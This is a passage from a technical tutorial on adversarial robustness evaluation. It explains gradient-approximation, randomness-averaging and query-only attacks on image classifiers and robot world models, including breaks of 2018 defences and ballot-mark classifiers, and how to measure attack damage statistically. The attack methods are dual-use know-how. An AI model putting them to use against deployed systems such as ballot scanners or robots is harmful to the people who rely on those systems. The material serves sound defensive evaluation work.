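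Athalye and colleagues tried running plain PGD with the stand-in in both passes against two defences. It did not work at all on one, and on the other it was many times less effective than using the stand-in only in the backward pass. With the stand-in in both passes, the attack optimises against an altered network and takes the gradient at a point the real network never reaches. With the real forward pass, only the direction of each step is approximate, although the attack usually needs more steps to make up for the errors.

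If g changes its input too much for the identity function to approximate it, the tester needs a closer approximation. Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones, with a one for every threshold below the value. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp. A tester can also train a small network to imitate g and backpropagate through that network.

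Some defences clean an image with a long optimisation loop that ends at a particular type of image, such as one that a generative model can produce. The attacker can then write x = h(z), where h is differentiable and returns only images that the loop would leave unchanged. This lets PGD run on z using the gradient of f(h(z)), without differentiating the loop.

### Averaging over randomness

If a defence applies a random transformation t to the input, the attacker wants to raise the average loss over all draws of t. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from samples:

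1. Draw k transformations.
2. Compute the gradient of L(t(x)) with respect to x for each one.
3. Average the k gradients and take one PGD step.
4. Draw new transformations for the next step.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over k random draws at each step. The random error in this average shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, and Athalye and colleagues found that ten draws per step were enough to attack a network that randomly switches off neurons.

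The fresh draws in step 4 matter. One 2018 defence resized each image at random and padded it to 331 × 331 pixels, which allows about 12,500 combinations of size and position. Its designers tested it with an attack on a small fixed set of these patterns and reported 32.8% robust accuracy. They called an attack over many more patterns "computationally impossible", but an attacker does not need to cover all the patterns at every step. Athalye and colleagues cut the accuracy to 0.0% using EOT with new samples, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong on all ten of ten draws.

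### Estimating the gradient from outputs

An attacker who can read the loss, or the scores needed to compute it, can estimate the gradient by changing one input value at a time and measuring how the loss changes. This takes two queries per value, or 301,056 queries to estimate the gradient once for a 224 × 224 colour image.

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) changes all the values at once:

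1. Draw a vector u whose entries are +1 or −1 at random.
2. Query the loss at x + cu and at x − cu, for a small number c.
3. Divide the difference by 2c, which gives approximately g·u, the slope along u.
4. Multiply this number by u.
5. Repeat for q vectors, average the results, and use the average as the gradient in PGD.

This works because of how the terms in each entry of the result average out. The first entry, for example, is (g₁u₁ + g₂u₂ + …)u₁. Since u₁² = 1, its first term is g₁, the value we want. Every other term contains a product such as u₂u₁, which is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the term averages to zero.

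The method needs no derivative of any operation inside the network. If c is large enough, the two queries fall on different sides of a rounding boundary, and their outputs reflect the jump that backpropagation doesn't capture. If c is too small, the two outputs may be identical.

### How good an estimate is

Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, derived the error of such estimates for probes of length 1. If the probes point in uniformly random directions in d dimensions, their formula reduces to

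cos² φ ≈ q / (d + q − 1),

where φ is the angle between the estimate and the true gradient. The reason is geometric. Each probe measures the gradient along one direction, and q random directions cover about q/d of its squared length. As long as q is much smaller than d, the cosine is about √(q/d).

| Probes per gradient | 32 × 32 colour image | 224 × 224 colour image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.003 |
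| 100 | 0.18 | 0.026 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 50,000 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

A cosine of 0.08 between the estimated and true gradients means that a short L2 step along the estimate raises the loss 8% as much as a step of the same length along the true gradient. That is still about 30 times the typical effect of a step in a single random direction, so an attack can succeed with poor estimates if it takes many steps.

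Reducing the number of dimensions helps more than adding probes. CIVA, described earlier, adjusts only 32 coefficients, so 64 queries, two per coefficient, would measure the whole gradient. Other attacks perturb a coarse grid and enlarge it to the size of the full image.

### Search and transfer

Square Attack uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. It repeatedly picks a random square region of the image, changes the perturbation there within the L∞ bound, queries the network, and keeps the change if the loss has risen. It needs the network's scores, but it can still work when the network's function has kinks, jumps or flat regions, as long as changing some squares changes the output.

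A transfer attack needs no queries. The attacker trains or downloads a surrogate network for the same task, runs PGD on it, and gives the resulting images to the target. This works to the extent that both networks make the same mistakes, and the attacker cannot correct the perturbation where they differ.

Cheng and colleagues combine the two sources by drawing probes that lean towards the surrogate's gradient. They use the cosine between that gradient and the true one to calculate how strongly the probes should lean. By their formula, 1,000 probes of a 224 × 224 colour image add so little information that an attacker should use the surrogate's gradient alone once its cosine with the true gradient exceeds about 0.11.

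The attacker can estimate this cosine without knowing the true gradient. One query gives the slope along the surrogate's gradient. To estimate the true gradient's length, the attacker measures the slopes along S random directions of length 1, sums their squares, multiplies by d/S and takes the square root. The cosine is approximately the slope along the surrogate's gradient divided by this length. The same method works for any candidate direction, so a white-box tester can also use it to compare a suspect gradient with its straight-through replacement.

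### Nine defences from 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine conference defences, and their results show how well each repair worked. The figures come from different data sets and budgets, so they cannot be used to rank the defences.

| Defence | Obstacle | What broke it | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | jumps between 0 and 1 | BPDA with a ramp | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG | rounding and random choices | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
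| Local intrinsic dimensionality, a detector | a measure of distance to neighbouring inputs | high-confidence examples made for the plain classifier | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | randomly removed neurons | EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | random preprocessing | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | a long generative loop | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | an optimisation loop | BPDA, in part | 55% |
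| Adversarial training | none | not broken | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | none | not broken | 15% |

Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training was reported to have 80% accuracy against its designers' white-box attack but only 67% against adversarial images transferred from another network, which was a warning sign. BPDA cut accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training alone does better than that, so the encoding had made the network weaker, probably because the designers trained the network against their own weak attack.

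The test of stochastic activation pruning had a simpler flaw. Its designers had used a single gradient step computed from a single random draw.

Defense-GAN is the one case where obfuscation partly worked. It replaces each image with the closest one that a generative model can produce. Athalye and colleagues found images that the generator can produce exactly and that still fool the classifier, so the defence would fail if its search were perfect. In practice, the search is imperfect and shifts these images slightly, so they no longer fooled the classifier. Attacking the real defence with BPDA succeeded on only 45% of images.

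### Ballot classifiers with no defence at all

The 2018 cases all involve something a designer added on purpose. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Manicke and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in ordinary networks that they had trained to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot. US voting-system guidelines require vendors to publish how their machines make this decision, which makes white-box attacks realistic.

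The task is so easy that the networks became extremely confident. For one marked bubble, a ResNet-20 network gave logits of 49.2 for "mark" and −48.6 for "no mark", which makes the probability of "no mark" about e^(−97.8), or 3 × 10⁻⁴³. Ordinary 32-bit numbers keep full precision only down to about 10⁻³⁸, and the program returned exactly 0. As described earlier, cross-entropy then has no gradient, so PGD got a zero for every pixel. A similar bubble had logits of 18.5 and −18.1. The smaller of its two probabilities, about 10⁻¹⁶, stayed above 0 and gave a usable gradient.

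When Mahmood and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on clearly blank or filled bubbles, all 1,000 test images had a zero gradient at the first PGD step. Random starts did not reliably solve the problem, because the gradient could also be zero at later points. They solved it with a margin loss, which for two classes is the difference between the logits. The table gives ResNet-20's robust accuracy under Auto-PGD with each loss. The "harder" training set also contained ambiguous marks.

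| Training set and loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Harder, margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Easy, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Easy, margin | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |

In the first row, accuracy rises with the budget and stays far above zero at 255/255, both signs of a faulty gradient. The third row is just as suspicious, because no classifier can withstand an unlimited budget.

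In the last row, the margin loss did no better than cross-entropy at 4/255 and 8/255, so the broken attack's figure of 100% may have been correct. A zero gradient makes a robustness result worthless as evidence without showing that the network is weak.

### Compression as a defence

*Keep It Real* tests defences that compress and restore an image before a ResNet-50 network classifies it. Some compression models aim only to stay close to the original, while others also invent realistic detail, such as the texture of leaves. The tests compared three gradients on ImageNet photographs: the true gradient through the compression model, the straight-through gradient, and the gradient of a U-Net, a network trained to imitate the compression model. For JPEG, the "true" gradient comes from a smoothed version. These are the accuracies after ten steps of PGD at 4/255:

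| Compression model | No attack | True gradient | Straight-through | U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 78.8% | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| JPEG | 70.3% | 8.7% | 18.7% | 5.2% |
| ELIC | 60.0% | 16.4% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| HiFiC (realistic) | 61.5% | 11.8% | 44.7% | 24.0% |
| CRDR (realistic) | 61.7% | 35.9% | 56.4% | 47.6% |

Hyperprior is fully differentiable, but a tester who used only its true gradient would have concluded that it was almost perfectly robust. As a control, the paper replaced the gradient through Hyperprior with a random vector and ran 400 steps at 16/255. Accuracy was 76.6% with the random vector and 77.8% with the true gradient, so the true gradient guided the attack no better than noise.

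For the two realistic models, the true gradient was clearly the best of the three. Its lead was small at 8/255, where attacks using it reduced CRDR's accuracy to 23.9%, compared with 26.6% for attacks using the U-Net. At 16/255 the U-Net sometimes did better. BPDA therefore does not always improve an attack. Replacing a true gradient that works discards information, but the replacement can still do better, so a tester has to run both.

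The paper concludes that realism gives real robustness and does not merely hide the gradient. The ranking of the gradients supports this less strongly than it seems to, because BPDA usually needs more steps than the true gradient, and ten steps were too few even for the true gradient. With 400 steps, the true gradient reduced CRDR's accuracy at 4/255 from 36.1% to 19.2% on a sample of 5,000 images. Accuracy in the same model's less realistic setting fell to 7.7%, so a difference remained, but at much lower accuracy.

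### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers with reinforcement learning, in which the network picks a label, partly at random, and gets a reward if the label is correct. On CIFAR-10, a small network trained this way kept 55.77% accuracy under 250 steps of L2 PGD with a budget of 7, compared with 5.00% for the same network with ordinary training.

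The advantage almost disappeared under other attacks:

| Attack | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| L2 PGD, ε = 7 | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| L∞ PGD, ε = 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 15.42% | 16.71% |
| Square Attack | 11.60% | 11.96% |
| Images made on the ordinary network | 5.81% | 8.29% |

Zou and colleagues attribute the first row to how the gradient changed during the attack. Successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 on the ordinary network but about −0.2 on the other, where each step therefore partly undid the one before. They argue that the L∞ attack is less affected because taking the sign discards the size of each entry. This is plausible, since a few large, erratic entries can dominate an L2 step while most of the signs remain useful. But a negative cosine is also typical of steps that overshoot, as in the two-variable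 loop, so smaller L2 steps would be a natural next test. The gradient's length at the clean images would not have revealed the problem, as it averaged 1.95 on one network and 2.16 on the other.

L2 PGD with a budget of 3.5 left the reinforcement-learned network with 65.52% accuracy, but the L∞ result proves that its robust accuracy at that budget is far lower. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an L∞ perturbation of 16/255 has an L2 length of at most 16/255 × √3,072, or 3.48, and is also allowed under the L2 budget of 3.5. The L∞ attack at 16/255 left the network with 4.18% accuracy, so its robust accuracy under the L2 budget cannot be higher than that. A tester can run this check on any pair of L2 and L∞ results without a new experiment.

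Zou and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training leaves the adversarial examples in place and only makes them harder to find. When they combined it with adversarial training, the network kept 32.41% accuracy under Square Attack, compared with 19.55% for adversarial training alone. Square Attack uses no gradients, so hidden gradients cannot directly explain this difference.

### A robot attacked through queries alone

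Li, Yang and Wang (2026), in *BadWAM*, attacked world-action models, which predict both the future and the robot's next actions. Their attacker sees only the actions the model returns. Each time the robot plans, the attacker searches for a change to the camera image, within an L∞ budget of about 8/255, that moves the planned actions as far as possible from the clean ones. The search uses 17 queries, one for the clean actions and two for each of eight SPSA-style steps.

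In a simulated benchmark of 40 handling tasks, one model's success rate fell from 96.5% to 43.1%. For two other models, Li and colleagues also report the effect of random noise within the same limit and of an attack with full access to the gradient:

| Model | No attack | Random noise | Query-only attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 98.1% | 71.0% | 61.5% | 49.2% |
| IDM | 98.4% | 75.2% | 66.1% | 52.8% |

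Random noise accounts for about three quarters of the drop that the query-only attack causes. This fits the cost formula, because a single probe per step gives very little information about a gradient with many thousands of entries. The attack also keeps the best perturbation it has tried, and picking the best of several nearly random ones would give it some advantage even without a useful gradient estimate.

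The objective may also make the search harder. It is a distance from the clean output, so its gradient is zero at the clean image, as described earlier, and a search that starts there gets nearly the same loss at x + cu and x − cu.

More queries strengthened the attack only slowly. In a variant that is also designed to keep the predicted future unchanged, increasing the number of perturbation queries from one to 32 lowered the Joint model's success rate from 67.8% to 60.3%. The time per plan rose from 2.6 to 28.7 seconds, although that includes the time the prototype spent collecting statistics.

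### Whether a hidden gradient counts as a defence

Some designers still present the failure of gradient attacks as a strength of their defence. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) puts a randomised set of four small filters in front of a classifier and trains them so that their gradients disagree. Guesmi and Shafique argue that this differs from earlier obfuscation because every filter stays differentiable. With these filters, one ImageNet classifier kept 74.30% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 when the attacker did not know about them. They also report gains against attackers who did.

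Their theoretical argument limits how well a perturbation made for one filter works on the others, but the defence must also withstand an informed attacker, who can optimise against all four together. If the four gradients have equal length and disagree completely, meaning they are at right angles to each other, their average has a cosine of 1/√4, or 0.5, with each of them. A small L2 step along the average therefore raises the loss for every filter at half the maximum rate. With only four filters, the attacker can compute this average exactly. Disagreement between the filters slows the attack but does not rule out a perturbation that works on all of them.

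Guesmi and Shafique's system may still be robust, since their training also includes attacked images, but failed gradient attacks cannot establish that. Because an attacker needs only one method that works, the designer has to show that every method fails, and the failure of one doesn't rule out the others.

A more modest argument for hiding gradients is that attacks then require more effort. Zou and colleagues argue this for reinforcement learning, noting that many evaluations still use plain PGD by default and that an attacker would need something more sophisticated. Athalye and colleagues reject this reasoning for white-box claims. In their view, a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

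Some attackers have limited time or queries. Someone who has to alter a robot's camera image before the robot makes its next plan cannot wait half a minute, and a company can limit how many queries a customer sends. Hiding the gradient adds little protection in these cases, because an attacker without the weights never had the gradient. An attacker with the weights can still use a black-box attack, so hiding the gradient adds no more computation than that attack requires.

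An attack can also take much less effort. For the ballot classifiers, the attacker only had to change one loss function. For the reinforcement-learned network, adversarial images made using an ordinary network of the same design reduced accuracy to 8.29% without any queries. Training the ordinary network took about 20 minutes on one GPU, compared with about 300 minutes for the network that was supposed to be harder to attack.

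## Measuring the damage an attack does

An attack can change a classifier's predicted label, shift an encoder's latent representation or make an agent fail at its task, and testers measure each kind of damage differently. In this table, N is the number of test inputs, f is the encoder and R is the reward an agent earns.

| Measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | correct inputs flipped ÷ inputs correct before the attack | How often does the attack work? |
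| Robust accuracy | inputs still correct ÷ N | How accurate is the model under attack? |
| Smallest successful perturbation | d(x) = smallest ‖δ‖ that makes the output wrong | How much change does this input need? |
| Robustness curve | ρ(ε) = inputs with d(x) > ε ÷ N | How does accuracy fall as the budget grows? |
| Area under the curve | ∫ ρ(ε) dε | How much change do inputs need on average? |
| Latent displacement | ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ | How far does the latent move? |
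| Share of distance closed | 1 − ‖f(x + δ) − z_target‖² ÷ ‖f(x) − z_target‖² | How close does the latent get to the target? |
| Loss of reward | (R_clean − R_attacked) ÷ R_clean | How much worse does the agent do its task? |

### Success rate and robust accuracy

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack flips 450 of those 900. The clean accuracy is 90%, the success rate is 450/900 = 50%, and the robust accuracy is 450/1,000 = 45%. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, connect the three:

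robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate).

The success rate leaves out the 100 images that the classifier got wrong from the start, because the attack did not cause those errors. Some definitions omit this restriction. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), for example, defines the success rate as the percentage of adversarial examples that cause misclassification. Applied to all 1,000 images, this definition gives 550 successes, or 55%. The inflation is worse for less accurate models. An attack that changes nothing would score 10% on this classifier and 57% on a model with a clean accuracy of 43%. Robust accuracy correctly counts the original errors as failures of the model, because every budget allows δ = 0.

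*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) lists "fooling ratio" and "evasion rate" as other names for the success rate. It also defines a misclassification rate, the share of all predictions that change under attack, which can be computed without the correct labels. If the attack also changed the predictions for 60 of the 100 images the network had already misclassified, this rate would be 51%, even if some of those changes corrected an error.

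A success rate also depends on whether the attack is targeted. On the same model, an attack could succeed 30% of the time when targeted and 90% when untargeted. Tramèr and colleagues note that researchers usually report targeted results when they propose an attack and untargeted results when they propose a defence, because those results make their claims stronger.

Testers who compare models with different clean accuracies must also choose whether to report the damage as percentage points of accuracy lost or as the share of clean accuracy lost. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran PGD on two models that answer questions about pictures. Without an attack, LLaVA answered 87.4% of 500 questions correctly and Llama 3.2 Vision answered 42.8%.

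| L∞ budget | LLaVA: points lost | LLaVA: share lost | Llama: points lost | Llama: share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 7.0 | 8% | 6.6 | 15% |
| 8/255 | 8.4 | 10% | 9.8 | 23% |
| 16/255 | 10.6 | 12% | 6.6 | 15% |
| 128/255 | 20.0 | 23% | 5.4 | 13% |

At 2/255 and 16/255, LLaVA lost more points than Llama but a smaller share of its correct answers. Fox and colleagues consider Llama more robust, mainly because it lost fewer points at large budgets. But Llama's losses did not grow between 8/255 and 128/255, which suggests the attack was weak. Meta also reports a clean accuracy of 75.2% for Llama on the full benchmark, so something in the set-up had probably lowered its accuracy before the attack. The scoring rule also accepted any answer that contained a reference answer, so "I do not know" would count as correct where the reference was "no".

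### Smallest perturbations and the curve over budgets

PGD with a fixed budget ε shows only whether it found a successful perturbation within that budget. To estimate the size of the smallest one, d(x), a tester can repeat the attack at several budgets. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead moved the image away from the clean original in small steps, with no effective limit, until the label changed. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) adapts Auto-PGD to shrink the allowed region after a success and enlarge it after a failure. All these methods give an upper bound on d(x), because the attack may have missed a smaller perturbation.

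The median of d(x) is the budget that flips half of the images. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) points out that some papers report this median and others report the success rate at a fixed budget, which makes their results hard to compare. The median shows where the robustness curve crosses 50%, and a fixed-budget result shows the curve's height at one value of ε, so neither can be calculated from the other.

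A small example shows why the whole curve matters. Suppose that five images need these changes, in grey levels, to fool two models:

| | Smallest perturbations | Robust accuracy at 4 levels | At 8 levels | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5, 5, 6, 6, 6 | 100% | 0% | 6 | 5.6 |
| Model B | 1, 2, 9, 12, 16 | 60% | 60% | 9 | 8 |

Model A is better at a budget of 4 levels and model B at 8. Scionis and colleagues found such reversals among real defences. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 models they tested, 17 shifted at least five places in the L2 ranking as the budget moved away from its usual value.

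The area under the complete curve equals the mean of d(x), because each image adds 1/N to the curve's height from ε = 0 until ε reaches d(x), and so contributes d(x)/N to the area. If the tester stops at a largest budget, images still classified correctly at that budget count as if they had failed there. The area then depends on the largest budget, so comparing two models requires using the same one for both.

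### Budgets in different norms

The usual budgets for CIFAR-10, 8/255 under L∞ and 0.5 under L2, each allow perturbations that the other forbids. Changing every value by 8/255 exceeds the L2 limit, and changing a single value by 0.5 exceeds the L∞ limit. A robust accuracy of 60% for one model under L2 and 50% for another under L∞ therefore doesn't show which model is more robust. A comparison is valid only when one allowed region lies inside the other, as in the earlier check on the network trained by reinforcement learning.

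Even two versions of the L2 norm can give opposite trends. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measure the size of a change by its mean squared error, which is the squared L2 length divided by the number of input values. They attacked a classifier of vegetable seeds built on CLIP, a widely used image encoder, and recorded the error that was enough to fool it on 90% of images. This error fell from 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ for 64 × 64 images to 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ for 400 × 400 images, so the larger images seem ten times easier to attack. Converted to L2 length, the same results rise from 0.15 to 0.29. The trends differ because the larger images have 39 times as many values, so a smaller average change per value still adds up to a greater total length.

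### Pixel budgets and visibility

An L∞ budget limits how much each value changes but not the pattern of the changes. Smooth shading of eight grey levels may escape notice even when speckle of the same size is visible. Visibility also depends on the background, and *VIP* (2025) reports that perturbations show up more in uniform areas than in textured ones.

Researchers therefore add perceptual measures. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images patch by patch, and identical images score 1. LPIPS compares the features that a neural network computes from the two images, and identical images score 0. *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, gives both as averages:

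| L∞ budget | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

At 8/255, the standard deviation of LPIPS was 0.07, so the same budget distorted some images much more than others. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) provides reference points for these numbers. Its attack at 8/255 had an average LPIPS of 0.067, compared with 0.006 for saving the image as a high-quality JPEG and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. Some of the attack's changes were noticeable on close inspection, so the paper does not claim that they are invisible.

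Studies with human viewers also show that the budget is a poor guide to how visible an attack is. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people each saw 40 pictures attacked by four methods, all with a budget of 16 grey levels, and chose the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of one method's images, 54% of another's and about 30% of each of the other two's. These figures rank the methods but are not detection rates, because viewers had to pick half of the pictures and the percentages would therefore average 50% however visible the changes were.

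In a second test, the viewers also saw clean images and labelled every image "clean" or "perturbed". They called 42% of the attacked images perturbed at 16 levels and 27% at 8 levels. These rates measure detection only when compared with the share of clean images that the viewers called perturbed. If that share were also 42%, the viewers would have been unable to distinguish the images attacked at 16 levels from clean ones.

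Visibility and success can also change independently. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) raised the budget of a black-box attack on medical image classifiers from 2/255 to 32/255. For one type of network, the success rate rose only from 75.5% to 79.0%, while image quality fell steadily. A tester who compares the visibility of two attacks should use the same images for both. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) compares attacks only on images where both succeeded, because otherwise the stronger attack's average would include harder images.

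### Damage to a latent and to a task

The units of a latent are arbitrary, so a displacement is only meaningful relative to a reference distance. For LeWorldModel, Bhosikar and colleagues use the median distance between the latents of unrelated scenes, which is 19.7. Their attack had to move the latent by 7 to 18 units, or 36% to 91% of that distance, to make a block appear elsewhere.

However, the latent's displacement is not proportional to the change in the scene. Actually moving the block in the picture by 16 pixels shifted the latent by 59% of the distance between unrelated scenes, while moving it 32 pixels shifted the latent by only 88%. Displacement also depends on which object moves. A one-pixel move of the block shifted the latent three times as far as a one-pixel move of the agent that pushes it.

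For a targeted attack on a latent, the share of distance closed is more informative. In the earlier example with two outputs, one sign step lowered the squared distance to the target from 1.25 to 0.70, which closes 1 − 0.70/1.25 = 44% of it. The share is negative if the latent moves away from the target. Squaring the distance makes the share closed look larger. An attack that closes 97% of the squared distance closes only 83% of the ordinary distance, since √0.03, or 17%, remains. The attack by Sabour's group at 10 grey levels closed 88% of the ordinary distance, which is almost 99% of the squared distance.

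For an agent, the most direct measure of damage is the reward it loses under attack. Dividing that loss by the reward it earns without an attack makes tasks comparable only if a useless agent earns zero. Suppose an agent that acts at random earns 300 points and a working one earns 900. An attack that cuts the working agent's reward to 300 has made it useless, but the calculation gives a loss of only 67%. The tester can correct this by subtracting the useless agent's score from both rewards before calculating the loss.

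The normalisation also matters when testers compare agents. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang and colleagues divide the area under the curve of reward against budget by the range of budgets and by a fixed constant, which is 1,000 for one set of control tasks. They call the result "clean-normalized", but the constant is the same for every agent. Dreamer-Pro averaged 859 without an attack, so it would score only about 0.86 even if attacks had no effect. Under one of the five attacks it scored 0.30, and another agent, R2-Dreamer, scored 0.42. Dividing by each agent's own clean reward instead gives 0.35 and 0.45, so R2-Dreamer stays ahead by a smaller margin.

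### Circular measurement

A large improvement in the loss that PGD optimises shows that the search worked, but that loss may not measure the harm the tester cares about. Scoring the attack on the same loss is circular and makes almost any working attack look strong. For example, an attack that minimises the distance to a target latent will nearly always end close to the target, but this doesn't show whether the system now treats the false scene as real.

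This is less of a problem for classifiers, because the tester counts the harm directly, as wrong labels. The loss is still not a substitute for that count. Tramèr and colleagues found defences whose designers had tested them with a loss that was a poor proxy for the attack's success, so an attack could fail even if it found the best possible value of that loss.

Claims about visibility can also be circular. *DASH* (2025) presents an attack that uses SSIM to limit the perturbation, so a good SSIM score for its images shows only that the attack stayed within its limit. An independent check of visibility would require human viewers or a measure the attack did not use.

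Bhosikar and colleagues avoid circularity by measuring success with a probe that the attack never used, a small network that reads the positions of objects from the latent. They trained it only on clean images, where its median error for the block was 1.2 pixels. They count a success when the probe places the object closer to the false position than to the true one. On 80 images of a simulated robot arm, the attack succeeded in moving the arm in 59% of images at 4/255 and in 73% at 8/255. The squared distance it closed was 82% at 4/255 and 80% at 8/255, which alone suggests equal strength.

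A probe has limits of its own. It may misread attacked latents, which can differ from the clean ones it learned from, and its success criterion may not match the task. At 4/255, Bhosikar and colleagues tried to make the block appear either 17 or 35 pixels from its true position:

| False position | Probe reads block nearer the false position | Planner succeeds (87.0% without attack) |
|---|---|---|
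| 17 pixels away | 73% | 32.3% |
| 35 pixels away | 24% | 25.0% |

The second attack did more damage to the planner, even though it mostly failed as measured by the probe. This is likely because the planner fails whenever the block ends up more than about 9 pixels from the goal. Making the block appear 15 pixels from its true position is enough to cause that, but it still counts as a failed attack on the probe's measure, because the block appears closer to its true position than to a false one 35 pixels away.

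The final outcome is therefore the best measure of harm, but it depends on the task as well as the network. In a task with a cube, the attack at 8/255 closed 97% of the squared distance, but success fell only from 70.0% to 53.2%. In 73% of those episodes, the cube was already close enough to its goal before the robot moved. A tester who reported only the task result might have concluded that the encoder had resisted the attack.

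### Intervals and paired comparisons

A rate measured on a sample of inputs is uncertain. The Wilson interval, which Bhosikar and colleagues use for their success rates, works well even for small samples and rates near 0% or 100%. For a measured rate p on n independent inputs, its ends are

[p + k²/2n ± k·√(p(1 − p)/n + k²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + k²/n),

with k = 1.96 for 95% confidence. In the 1,000-image example, the success rate of 450 out of 900 has an interval from 46.7% to 53.3%, and the robust accuracy of 45% has one from 41.9% to 48.1%.

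Twenty trials give much wider intervals:

| Successes in 20 trials | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 10 | 50% | 30% to 70% |
| 15 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
| 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |

An attack that failed in all 20 trials may still work on one input in seven. The width of the confidence interval shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many trials. The interval for an average reward behaves similarly. If rewards are roughly normally distributed, the 95% interval for an average over 20 episodes, the number Zhang and colleagues use, extends about 0.47 standard deviations to each side. That interval applies only to the agent they tested. Another agent trained the same way might have different weaknesses, which more episodes with the first agent would not reveal.

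Comparing clean and attacked runs on the same inputs usually gives a narrower interval. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80 of 100 episodes without an attack and 70 with one. If the two runs use different episodes, the drop of 10 points has an interval from about −2 to 22 points, so the attack may have done nothing. If they use the same episodes, the tester can count b, the episodes that only the clean run completes, and c, those that only the attacked run completes. The drop is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

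√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n.

With b = 12 and c = 2, the standard error is 3.6 points and the interval runs from about 3 to 17 points. The interval is narrower because the 86 episodes with the same result in both runs add no noise to the difference.

Bhosikar and colleagues ran each episode with and without the attack, using the same starting state and the same random numbers in the planner. For the cube task, the paired interval for the drop in success rate runs from 11 to 23 points, or about 6 points either side of the middle. Treating the two runs as independent would widen that to about 8 points either side. Pairing also avoids the larger error of comparing success rates from different sets of episodes. On the block-pushing task, the planner's clean success rate was 96% on the episodes from the original LeWorldModel test but 87% on the new ones. Subtracting the attacked result of 32.3%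 from the published 96% would have overstated the damage by nine points.

Pairing lets even 20 trials show that an attack has some effect. If an attack did nothing, a changed outcome would be equally likely to go either way. The probability that six changed outcomes would all go the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. Six new failures and no new successes are therefore fairly good evidence of an effect, but they leave its size very uncertain.

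### Worst case and average

An attack with several restarts succeeds on an input if any restart fools the model, so the tester has to combine the restarts for each input before averaging over inputs. Suppose two restarts each fool the model on 40% of images. The average success rate, which is what an attacker can expect from one run, is 40%. The worst-case rate, which an attacker can achieve by trying both restarts, is 40% if they fool the model on the same images and 80% if they have none in common.

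Averaging over different attacks can hide a weakness. Zhang and colleagues give R2-Dreamer an average score of 0.452 on the control tasks, but that includes its 0.819 under random noise. The five attacks alone average 0.379, and the strongest lowers the score to 0.350. Each attack score is itself the mean of a one-step and a ten-step attack, so the worst-case score is probably lower still.

Taking the worst case can also exaggerate the damage if the system is random. Even without an attack, a planner that succeeds in 87% of independent runs has about a 50% chance of failing at least once in five runs. A tester who tried five perturbations and kept the worst outcome for each episode would count those failures as damage. To avoid this, the tester can choose the perturbation using its loss or a first set of runs, then measure the damage in new runs with fresh random numbers.

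## Judging whether the attack was strong enough

If a model keeps 60% robust accuracy under PGD, PGD failed on 60% of the inputs. A better attack might succeed on some of those, so the true robust accuracy is at most 60%.

### Upper and lower limits

One successful perturbation within the budget proves that an input is vulnerable. An attack can miss such a perturbation, so a failed search does not prove that the input is robust. As long as the tester checks that every perturbation respects the budget, a weak attack can therefore make a model look more robust than it is, but not less.

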